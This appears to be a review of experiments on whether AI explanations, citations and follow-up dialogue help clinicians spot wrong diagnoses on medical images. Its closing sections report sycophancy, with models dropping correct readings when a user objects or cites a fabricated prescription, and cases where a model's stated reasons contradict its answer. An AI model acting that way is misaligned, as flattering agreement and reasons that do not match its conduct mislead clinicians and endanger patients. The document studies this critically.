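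1. The physician read a short patient history and opened the X-ray.
2. The advice appeared with an explanation and a confidence level between 65% and 94%. It was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.
3. The physician accepted, edited or rejected the advice and gave a final diagnosis.

For half the experiment's design, the explanation was a box around the region said to support the diagnosis. For the other half, it was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with text explaining that the AI had found the two images similar. Each physician saw only one type. The team published these results in 2024:

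| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right, especially with findings that are easy to overlook. For a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a box reached the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with an example image. When the advice was wrong, the difference between the groups was small and could be chance. However, each physician received only two wrong suggestions, which may have been too few to detect a real difference.

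Across all the X-rays, physicians were right 75.7% of the time with boxes and 70.7% with example images, so the boxes gave a net benefit in this experiment. But neither explanation made physicians good at catching the simulated AI's errors. Someone who accepted its every suggestion would have scored about 75%, almost the same as physicians with boxes.

To find out why boxes helped, the team calculated "simple trust", which measures how fast a physician's diagnosis moves toward or away from the advice. Roughly, a physician who fully adopts a suggestion after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who takes 20, and one who quickly rejects it gets a large negative score. The team interprets a high score as "reliance without verification".

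Speed alone doesn't prove that physicians skipped the check, because a box shows them where to look and may help them verify the advice faster. But simple trust was higher with boxes by nearly the same amount for wrong advice as for right advice. If the boxes had mainly made checking easier, physicians should have been quicker to reject the wrong suggestions.

The two groups of physicians gave similar ratings for the usefulness of the advice and for their confidence in their diagnoses, even though the boxes had changed their speed and accuracy. No physician saw both types of explanation, so none could compare them. Still, a hospital that relied on such ratings to choose between the two would have missed the difference in speed and accuracy.

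The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether either type was better than a bare label. Radiologists on the team made the explanations by hand, so the results show how physicians respond to a plausible box, regardless of whether a real model's box would reflect what produced its answer.

### Labels against full reasoning

NVIDIA's test of its X-ray model, NV-Reason-CXR, did compare labels with reasons in words. Myronenko and colleagues had two experienced radiologists read the same ten chest X-rays, eight of them abnormal, under three conditions that always came in this order:

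1. The radiologist read the X-ray without AI and dictated a full report.
2. After a short distraction, the radiologist saw the X-ray again with the model's list of abnormalities and could revise the report.
3. After another distraction, the radiologist saw it with the model's full reasoning and a ready-made report to copy and edit.

Both the labels and the full reasoning made the radiologists feel more confident, but the full reasoning scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale. The radiologists mostly agreed that the full reasoning had improved their final decision, and mostly disagreed that the labels had. Abnormal cases took about 5.5 minutes without AI and 2.5 minutes with the full reasoning and report. Normal cases took about the same time either way, because hospital software already starts from a template for a normal report.

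The radiologists said they preferred the longer output because a label such as "pneumothorax" saved them little time. They still had to find the pneumothorax and describe it. The model's reasoning also helped one reader notice a windpipe displaced to the right, which they had overlooked. In another case, where the radiologist's report had been vague, the reasoning pointed to a granuloma, a small area of inflamed tissue, and that diagnosis proved correct.

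None of this shows that the extra trust was warranted. The team didn't measure whether the radiologists' diagnoses became more accurate, or plant wrong advice to see whether they would reject it. The model made at least one mistake, a tube reported in error, and a reader marked it down for that. That one case isn't enough to estimate how many errors the readers missed.

The fixed order is another problem, because the radiologists had already read the X-ray without AI and reviewed it with the labels before they saw the reasoning. They might have felt more confident and worked faster on a third look whatever the model wrote. The 5.5 minutes were for dictating a report from scratch and the 2.5 minutes were for editing a ready-made one, so the difference doesn't show how much time the reasoning saved. A label-only classifier with a report template might have saved some of that time too.

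The radiologists also agreed that the AI had not biased them toward wrong conclusions. This is weak evidence, because anyone who knew that a suggestion had misled them would presumably have corrected the mistake. The Johns Hopkins experiment is another reason for doubt, because explanations changed what physicians did but not how they rated the advice.

In 2026, Myronenko and colleagues repeated the exercise with NV-Reason-CT and ten CT scans, again with two radiologists, but without the labels-only condition. The average time fell from 26.25 minutes to 13.13. The radiologists gave an average of 4.70 out of 5 when asked whether the output made them more confident, but only 2.60 when asked whether it had found something they missed. Much of the added confidence therefore seems to have come from output that matched their own readings.

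A radiologist can have good reason to be more confident when the model agrees with them, but how much more depends on how well the model detects that finding. On NIH scans, the model had an AUROC of 0.97 for pleural effusion but only 0.67 for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, though the second figure is based on just 43 scans with a clot. Even so, a radiologist should be much less reassured when the model agrees that there is no clot than when it agrees that there is no effusion. An overall confidence rating can't show whether the radiologists made that distinction.

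The CT paper says that memory and reading order may have influenced its results, which it describes as preliminary perceptions, and calls for separate studies of accuracy and safety. In every case, both radiologists said they would re-examine the scan if the AI disagreed with them. Doing so would be useful when the AI is right, but the study recorded only that they intended to.

### What doctors say they want

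Doctors generally say they want explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, of whom 15% were medical students and only 12% worked in radiology. In all, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, including 64% who agreed strongly.

The participants rated several kinds of explanation for chest X-rays on a five-point scale. For use in practice, they rated a written report with a box marking the location highest, at 3.88. A report alone scored 3.36, a chatbot 2.76, barely above no explanation at 2.64, and a heat map 2.42. This small group wanted reasons, but preferred a report with a marked location to a conversation. However, the participants judged sample exchanges, and people who could ask their own questions might rate a chatbot differently.

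Participants in the survey also saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each kind of explanation. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Even with their favourite format, a box combined with a report, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. With so few examples of each format, it is impossible to tell whether the explanation or the particular X-ray misled them.

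One of the paper's sample explanations shows how text could also have helped. The AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report beneath it describes a small pneumothorax and calls the lungs "otherwise clear". Comparing the two would have given a doctor a reason to doubt the diagnosis, which the label alone did not do.

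## Whether stated reasons help clinicians catch a wrong reading

Few wrong readings are as openly contradictory as a report that describes a pneumothorax but gives a diagnosis of atelectasis. To test whether stated reasons help clinicians catch errors in general, researchers have to give some clinicians the reasons and others only the conclusions, include some wrong conclusions, and count how often each group accepts the wrong ones. Two experiments did this with reasons in words, and their results seem to conflict. In one, step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more accurate. In the other, doctors and students accepted more of the AI's mistakes when the explanation was text than when it was a heat map.

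### GPT-4's advice to 101 radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported the more encouraging experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge quiz. Each case had a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis without any options to choose from, and only fully correct answers counted.

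A group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice that GPT-4 had generated from the text and images, and the team left GPT-4's mistakes in. Each of these radiologists saw only one of three formats. The brief output named a single diagnosis, with no explanation or a short one that mostly restated the case. The list gave the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The third format gave a single diagnosis with a chain-of-thought explanation.

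| Advice | Radiologists | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief output | 24 | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 30 | 209 words | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points |
| Chain-of-thought | 23 | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Radiologists with chain-of-thought explanations also beat those with the list by 9.7 points and those with the brief output by 7.2. The comparison with the brief output matters most here because it is the closest to comparing reasons with a bare label. It is also the less certain of the two, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2 points. This advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level after the analysis adjusted for the radiologists' experience and similar traits.

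The brief output averaged 63 words and often gave the reader something to judge besides the diagnosis, so the experiment mostly compared short explanations with longer ones, not explanations with labels alone.

### Where the gain came from

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses much less often with chain-of-thought explanations than with the list of five, but the explanations were no better than the brief output. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with chain-of-thought explanations gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those with the brief output did so 25.0% of the time if its short rationale was correct and 30.6% if it wasn't. With the list of five, the figures were 63.3% and 80.0%. These results support only part of the team's view that the written reasoning helped radiologists judge the advice, so that they followed it when it was right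 and overrode it when it was wrong.

Based on the adherence figures and group sizes, clinicians followed about 92% of correct diagnoses when given chain-of-thought explanations and 89% when given the brief output. They followed about 30% and 28% of wrong diagnoses, respectively.

| Per 100 cases | Brief output | Chain-of-thought | List of five (first choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right | 75 | 80 | 65 |
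| … and followed | 67 | 74 | 49–57 |
| … and rejected | 8 | 6 | 8–16 |
| GPT-4 wrong | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| … and followed | 7 | 6 | 22–28 |
| … and rejected | 18 | 14 | 7–13 |

A radiologist can reach the correct diagnosis either by following correct advice or by rejecting wrong advice and finding the answer alone. Radiologists reached 74 correct diagnoses by following correct advice when they saw chain-of-thought explanations, and 67 when they saw the brief output. That difference of seven accounts for nearly all of the 7.2-point advantage of chain-of-thought explanations, so rejecting wrong advice contributed almost nothing to it.

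GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, which accounts for four or five of the seven extra correct diagnoses per 100. The rest came from radiologists accepting right diagnoses slightly more often. In a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with chain-of-thought explanations as with the brief output. The format itself may therefore have had some effect, but radiologists could have produced this result by accepting right diagnoses more readily, without catching more wrong ones.

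Errors in the reasoning didn't seem to make the radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. With chain-of-thought explanations, they followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was incorrect. If they had decided by checking the reasoning, the flawed explanations should have lowered acceptance. They may instead have recognised that the diagnosis fitted the images.

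The team also compared the formats using only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all of them. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the brief output, 94.0% with chain-of-thought explanations and 95.8% with the list. Chain-of-thought explanations had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI advice made the most difference. Given the group sizes, the percentages are consistent with the analysis including eight of the 20 cases, and the high accuracy suggests that GPT-4 was right on all eight. The comparison therefore can't show whether any format helped radiologists catch errors.

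Radiologists who reject a wrong diagnosis must also find the right one, and more than half the time they did not. GPT-4 alone scored higher than any group of radiologists, so those with chain-of-thought explanations must have been right less than 80% of the time. In every 100 cases, 74 of their correct diagnoses came from following the model, so at most six came from the 14 cases in which they rejected a wrong diagnosis. In the other eight or more, they replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

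The list results are the clearest warning in the experiment. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Most radiologists still gave the first choice as their answer. The paper cites older psychological research in which a list of named possibilities made people less likely to think of others. That might explain the four cases where the correct diagnosis wasn't on the list, but not the three where it was. The list was also the longest of the three formats and justified every entry, so the amount of explanation can't be what protects a reader.

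All the results on error-catching come from very few errors. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases with chain-of-thought explanations, five with the brief output and seven with the list, so the groups weren't always judging the same mistakes. The GPT-4 version dates from February 2024, and newer models probably make fewer and different mistakes.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, deliberately included wrong advice in their experiment. They recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mainly from the UK and Romania, who had some training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

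Participants saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, and with both. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but a single network had made all the suggestions. It chose the finding before generating a sentence or two to support it, in the style of a radiology report, so the text couldn't have produced the suggestion.

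Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both text and map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a map alone. If 30 of every 100 suggestions are wrong, that is about two more accepted errors per 100. Overall, participants with text agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% for those with the other explanations.

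To find out when an explanation helps, three radiologists rated how correct each one was on a seven-point scale. An explanation for a wrong suggestion can still score well if it describes real features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four cases:

| Case | Suggestion | Explanation | The paper's example |
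|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Worse half | The AI wrongly suggests atelectasis, and its poor explanation helps readers notice |
| Confusing | Right | Worse half | The AI correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs), but its poor explanation makes readers doubt it |
| Misleading | Wrong | Better half | The AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs and supports it with a good explanation |
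| Convincing | Right | Better half | The AI correctly suggests pneumonia and explains it well |

An explanation helps a reader in the revealing and convincing cases, where its quality matches that of the suggestion. In those cases, text and a saliency map together made participants 6.3 points more accurate than the suggestion alone and 7.1 points more accurate than text alone. In the confusing and misleading cases, participants generally did better without an explanation. A saliency map lowered their accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination lowered it by 3.9, though the second drop could be due to chance.

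In the misleading cases, where the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was good, participants who saw a written explanation agreed with the suggestion 10.1 points more often than participants who saw no explanation. This is the most direct evidence that written reasons can be worse than a bare label. The same tendency to agree helped in the confusing cases, where the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. Participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with a map, because the poor explanation didn't stop them from accepting the suggestion. Participants seem to have been influenced more by the presence of text than by its content.

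On average, participants ranked text first of the four conditions and the saliency map last, below no explanation. They also guessed that the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the system with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Some of these effects are no longer significant after correcting for the paper's many comparisons, but the benefit of text and map together in the revealing and convincing cases remains significant. The combination probably helps because the map shows the reader where to check what the text describes, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

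### When the explanation exposes the flaw

A radiologist should be suspicious when a model's stated reason for diagnosing a pneumothorax is a chest drain. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour, then a computer science doctoral student at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested whether clinicians notice when an explanation shows that a model is relying on something irrelevant. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who work with chest X-rays but don't specialise in them. They read short accounts of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways.

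According to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, the clinicians came from hospitals in 13 states and each saw six AI predictions, half of them from deliberately biased models. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw a heat map of the regions the model had used. For a biased model, the map highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in a patient over 80.

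The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reported that heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which wasn't statistically significant.

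The heat maps accurately showed what the models relied on, which the team knew because it had built the models. Anyone who understood the heat maps would have found the reasons implausible, which should have helped clinicians catch the errors. But a clinician had to work out that a bright patch over bone meant the model was relying on age, and then recognize that age was a bad reason. "The clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself," Jabbour said. A sentence such as "the bones suggest that the patient is elderly" would remove the first difficulty, which is an argument for words over heat maps. The experiment didn't test written explanations, however, and a language model's explanation might leave out age even if the model relied on it.

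### Citations that seem to support the answer

Some systems give sources as well as reasons. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe one they built, CORA, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks before it answers a question and shows the passages it used. They tested it on 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, using multiple-choice questions in text, so the experiment is about medical knowledge rather than reading images.

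Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer and its citations. Before keeping or changing the original answer, the physician rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones.

The citations had opposite effects on safety depending on whether CORA was right:

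| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when at least one citation looked supportive, but almost never when the citations looked unconvincing. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can appear to prove an answer when it is only related to it. Such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because the physician believes the answer has been checked.

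However, trusting the supportive citations was sensible on average. The first column covers 144 disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, and CORA was right in 121 of them. If the physicians had switched to CORA's answer every time, they would have ended up with 121 right answers instead of 101.

The citations may not have caused the physicians to change their minds. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and one who had already begun to doubt the original choice might have rated the same passage more favourably. Every physician saw citations, so there was no comparison group without them. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

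### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once accuracy and error-catching are kept apart. Suppose that a model is right in a share *p* of cases, and that an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by *a* points and acceptance of wrong advice by *w* points. Let *r* be the chance that someone who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer. Then

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × r × w

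For a yes/no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, so *r* is 1. Suppose an explanation is persuasive and makes clinicians 5 percentage points more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy then rises by 4 points if the model is right 90% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by 2 points if it is right 30% of the time. In an experiment with a good model, explanations can therefore improve decisions even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes.

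A team including Spitzer found this pattern outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who weren't car dealers to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. The formula gives a gain of about 2.9 points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3), with no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

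Persuasive advice could reduce accuracy even less for the radiologists who worked with GPT-4, because they had to produce a diagnosis from memory and *r* was at most six in 14. A radiologist who would probably have been wrong anyway loses little accuracy by following a wrong suggestion, while a right suggestion provides a diagnosis the radiologist might not have thought of. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI had already named the finding, and the participants only had to judge whether it was there. When they accepted a wrong suggestion, they would usually have answered correctly without it.

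The two experiments also differed in how explanations related to errors. Kayser and colleagues chose X-rays so that explanations of every quality were well represented, and their set therefore included misleading cases. With GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation, so all four errors resembled the revealing case. Radiologists who saw these explanations still followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the brief output. Nobody has measured how common the four cases are in a conversational system that a hospital might buy. That frequency matters more than the average quality of the explanations, because if a system's explanations are equally good for wrong and correct readings, clinicians cannot use them to tell the two apart.

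Showing other evidence alongside the text may help only if readers act on conflicts between the two. In part of the used-car experiment, people could see separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. They accepted the advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, even though Mishra and colleagues had designed the experiment so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. When the verdicts disagreed, people's decisions hardly changed. This is a reason for caution about adding maps to text, though the participants were judging cars and had no medical training.

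Expertise probably explains some of the difference, but less than one might expect. A specialist can check a stated finding against the X-ray, while a student may have to take it on trust. In a small NVIDIA test comparing labels with full reasoning on chest X-rays, two experienced radiologists were more willing to re-examine an image if the AI gave its reasoning. Myronenko and colleagues report that one of them refined a conclusion after the model linked an enlarged heart and hazy lungs to possible heart failure. In that case the reasons helped a reader who had overlooked something, which doesn't show whether they help when the AI is wrong.

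Experience didn't reliably protect the dermatology physicians, although 20 of the 46 had practised for at least ten years after their training. Among the radiologists who used GPT-4, chain-of-thought explanations had a broadly similar effect across experience levels. Experts may also gain little from some explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further improvement.

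These experiments also didn't test written reports that wrongly describe a whole image as normal, a mistake that matters greatly in screening. The clinicians almost always had a proposed diagnosis, finding or answer to judge, and most of the patients were known to be ill.

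## What follow-up questions add to a written explanation

The clinicians in those experiments could read an explanation but couldn't reply to it, whereas Google promised a dialogue in 2023. A fixed explanation, however good, doesn't help a radiologist whose doubts it doesn't address. In a dialogue, the radiologist can ask about those doubts.

| Question | What a good answer provides | How the answer can mislead |
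|---|---|---|
| Where is the finding? | A place on the image to check | The model names the usual place for that disease |
| What would count against it? | A sign that could rule the finding out | The model says the sign is absent without checking |
| What else could it be? | Other diagnoses to compare with the image | The model makes up a list because someone asked for one |
| Can you look at this region again? | A fresh reading of one area | The model rewords its first reading |

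Asking what would count against a finding has some experimental support. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, arguments for and against an answer helped most when participants weren't confident they could solve the problem themselves. The groups were small, so the result is a reason to ask the question but doesn't prove that asking it works.

### One X-ray, two kinds of answer

In a hypothetical case, an elderly patient has a chest X-ray in bed, and a fold of skin on the patient's back leaves a line down the right side of the image. A conversational system reports a small pneumothorax on the right, citing the line as evidence. The doctor asks where the line runs, and the system correctly places it near the outer edge of the right upper lung. The doctor then asks whether any blood vessels are visible beyond the line. This is a good test because the space outside a collapsed lung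 contains only air, whereas lung vessels continue past a line caused by a skin fold.

Suppose the system can recheck the image. Software crops the region at full resolution and runs it through the image encoder again with the new question. The system answers that faint vessels continue past the line, so a skin fold is more likely, and withdraws its finding of pneumothorax. The doctor looks at the same spot and sees the vessels.

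Suppose the system can only elaborate on its first answer. The word "pneumothorax" is already in the conversation, and reports that mention one often add that no vessels are visible beyond the lung edge, so the system writes that no vessels are visible there. A doctor who checks the X-ray will catch the mistake, and the follow-up question will have helped by producing a specific claim to check. If the doctor doesn't check, the reply becomes a second reason to believe in the pneumothorax, even though it was based on the first answer and not on the X-ray.

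When asked to look again, a system that rechecks the image and one that only elaborates on its first answer would sound equally confident, so the difference shows only over many cases. Suppose a system reports a pneumothorax on 100 X-rays and is right about 80 of them. If it rechecks, it might stand by 76 of the right reports and 8 of the wrong ones, so the reports it stands by are right 90% of the time (76 of 84). If it elaborates, it might stand by all 80 right reports and 19 of the wrong ones, so the reports it stands by are right 81% of the time (80 of 99), and the doctor learns almost nothing by asking.

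Ordinary vision-language models can answer a follow-up question using image features that the first answer didn't use. They can't recover detail that the encoder lost, and a mistake in the first answer can carry over into later ones.

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) looked for such carry-over of mistakes in text by testing five language models on real threads of questions that patients had asked physicians online. Wrong answers were about three times as common by the third turn as at the start, and were 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after an earlier wrong answer. Some threads are harder than others, which would produce part of this pattern even if no mistake caused another.

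### Conversation compared with fixed explanations

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of dialogue in radiology. To do so, researchers would have to show two groups of radiologists the same images and the same AI reports, some of them wrong, and let only one group ask questions. Myronenko and colleagues trained NVIDIA's X-ray model on synthetic follow-up questions, but the radiologists in their study judged fixed text instead of asking the model questions.

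The closest experiment with radiologists and images tested a tool that is interactive but doesn't answer questions. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists report 50 chest X-rays with and without a model that suggested the next words as they typed. Average writing time fell from 114 to 105 seconds with the tool, and an automatic score for diagnostic accuracy was 0.37 with it and 0.40 without it. Both differences could be chance. One radiologist became 27% faster and another 9% slower. The model based each suggestion partly on what the radiologist had already written, so a mistake at the start of a report might have led to suggestions that fitted it.

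The best direct comparison of dialogue with fixed explanations is a study of loan decisions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each person first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change the decision. One group saw no explanation. The other groups could get the same kinds of explanation from a dashboard of charts, a scripted chatbot with set questions, or a GPT-4 chatbot that accepted any question.

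| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Person wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Person right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time in the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

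The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and every group would have done better by copying the AI. The clearest effect, in the fourth row, is that people who could ask GPT-4 anything gave up nearly all their correct answers that conflicted with the AI's. They did significantly worse on this measure than people with the dashboard, and took almost twice as long.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved people's understanding of the AI, but the paper's own tests did not support this. The GPT-4 group did worst on the one objective measure, which compared the details people considered most important with those that most influenced the AI. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system better than they do. Getting fluent answers to their own questions could easily strengthen that illusion.

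There are similar results from security research. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), people checking alerts about attacks on drones agreed with the AI more often with a chat interface than with a dashboard. With the chat interface, they were also less likely to stick to their own judgement when they should have, and their decisions were no more accurate.

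In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation helps people find a model's errors. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from too little data, so that it made systematic mistakes, and showed 42 people charts of how it worked. About half could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the rest had a fixed page of questions and answers. Later, without either kind of help, participants tried to identify where the model went wrong. They were correct about 33% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, and the two groups did not differ. Few participants had used the help much, and with so few people the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

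Evidence from people who work in healthcare is even more limited. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for a model that predicts heart disease from test results. The five participants found the chatbot easier to start with, and liked that the dashboard showed everything at once. All three who gave interviews wanted both in one tool.

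Conversation helped in one experiment with images. In Zhang (2023), *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, 120 people received fixed explanations of how a network had classified pictures. Half then discussed the explanations with an expert, and their understanding, trust and use of the explanations improved. Those who only read about the explanations showed no improvement. However, the expert was human, and the result supports the idea that people learn from asking questions provided that whoever answers knows the subject and isn't defending their own earlier answer.

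### When the doctor disagrees

A colleague's second opinion is valuable because the colleague may disagree. Language models tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, trace it to training that rewards answers people approve of. A model can learn from this training to agree with people, since they often approve of being told they are right.

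In a conversation about an X-ray, the doctor may state a mistaken view in a question, or may object after the model has given a correct reading.

In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 2,122 medical images with multiple-choice questions, and added a wrong opinion from a supposed patient, student or physician. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the user's wrong answer 46% of the time, GPT-4.1 59% and LLaVA-Med 99%. GPT-4.1 followed a patient who cited the internet more often (63% of cases) than an overconfident physician (50%).

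These rates are probably higher than a hospital would see. The team kept only prompts that had worked in early trials, and the measure also counts wrong answers that a model would have chosen without prompting. GPT-4.1 got only 66% right when nobody offered an opinion. All these models are also at least a year and a half old.

A question can mislead a model through a false premise, even if it states no opinion. A doctor who asks whether the fluid is on the left or the right implies that there is fluid. In an example from *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which uses everyday photographs, a model was asked where a licence plate was in a picture that had none. It wrote that it could see no plate, considered nearby signs as substitutes, and then chose a side anyway. Medical context can have a similar effect. In the 32 hard cases that Sharma and colleagues gave to leading systems, the models' answers followed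 a misleading patient history over images that showed the correct finding.

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to objections, using 400 yes/no questions about real X-rays and scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite, up to ten times. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a fabricated prescription with the wrong diagnosis. The four small open models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, ranging from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B. Across the whole experiment, about two-thirds of the reversals came at the first objection.

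The models' stated reasons did not reliably predict what they would do. In one conversation about a scan that showed both kidneys, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but switched to the wrong answer in the same reply. Across all four models, when a model had dismissed the prescription and kept its correct answer, it still reversed that answer by the end of the conversation 40% of the time.

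How often a model changes its answer under pressure depends heavily on the test. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) told six models that a senior radiologist, a panel of five, or official guidelines contradicted their answer. They counted an answer as resistant only if the model kept it in all three cases. On one set of radiology questions, the best model kept 30% of its correct answers and Qwen3-VL-8B kept none, although Qwen3-VL-8B was the most resistant of the four models in the test with the prescription.

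Six models are too few to establish Aranya and Desai's conclusion that the models that invent least are the most sycophantic, and the reversal in Qwen3-VL-8B's ranking is another reason to doubt it. Ahmed and colleagues also found that the model's reversals under one script fell from 77.8% to 47.3% when a passage added to the instructions said that any documents were synthetic and no real patient was involved. A hospital therefore can't assume that a published rate applies to its own set-up.

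### Why this weakens dialogue as a check

Suppose a doctor disputes 100 readings, 60 of which the system got right. If the system abandons 80% of its right readings, as in the test by Ahmed and colleagues, and 90% of its wrong ones, it switches to the doctor's view 84 times. The doctor is right in 36 of those cases, or 43%, compared with 40% of all 100 disputes. The system's agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the doctor is right, yet a doctor could easily take it for a second opinion.

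If a label-only classifier flags a pneumothorax and the doctor disagrees, the flag stays on the screen, and the disagreement may prompt another look or a call to a colleague. A sycophantic system removes the disagreement by agreeing with the doctor. In the 48 cases where its original answer was right, the conversation leaves the doctor more confident in a wrong reading than they would have been without it.

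When Yuan and colleagues asked models to revise their answers without suggesting different ones, many changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. A doctor who routinely asks "Are you sure?" could make such a model less accurate.

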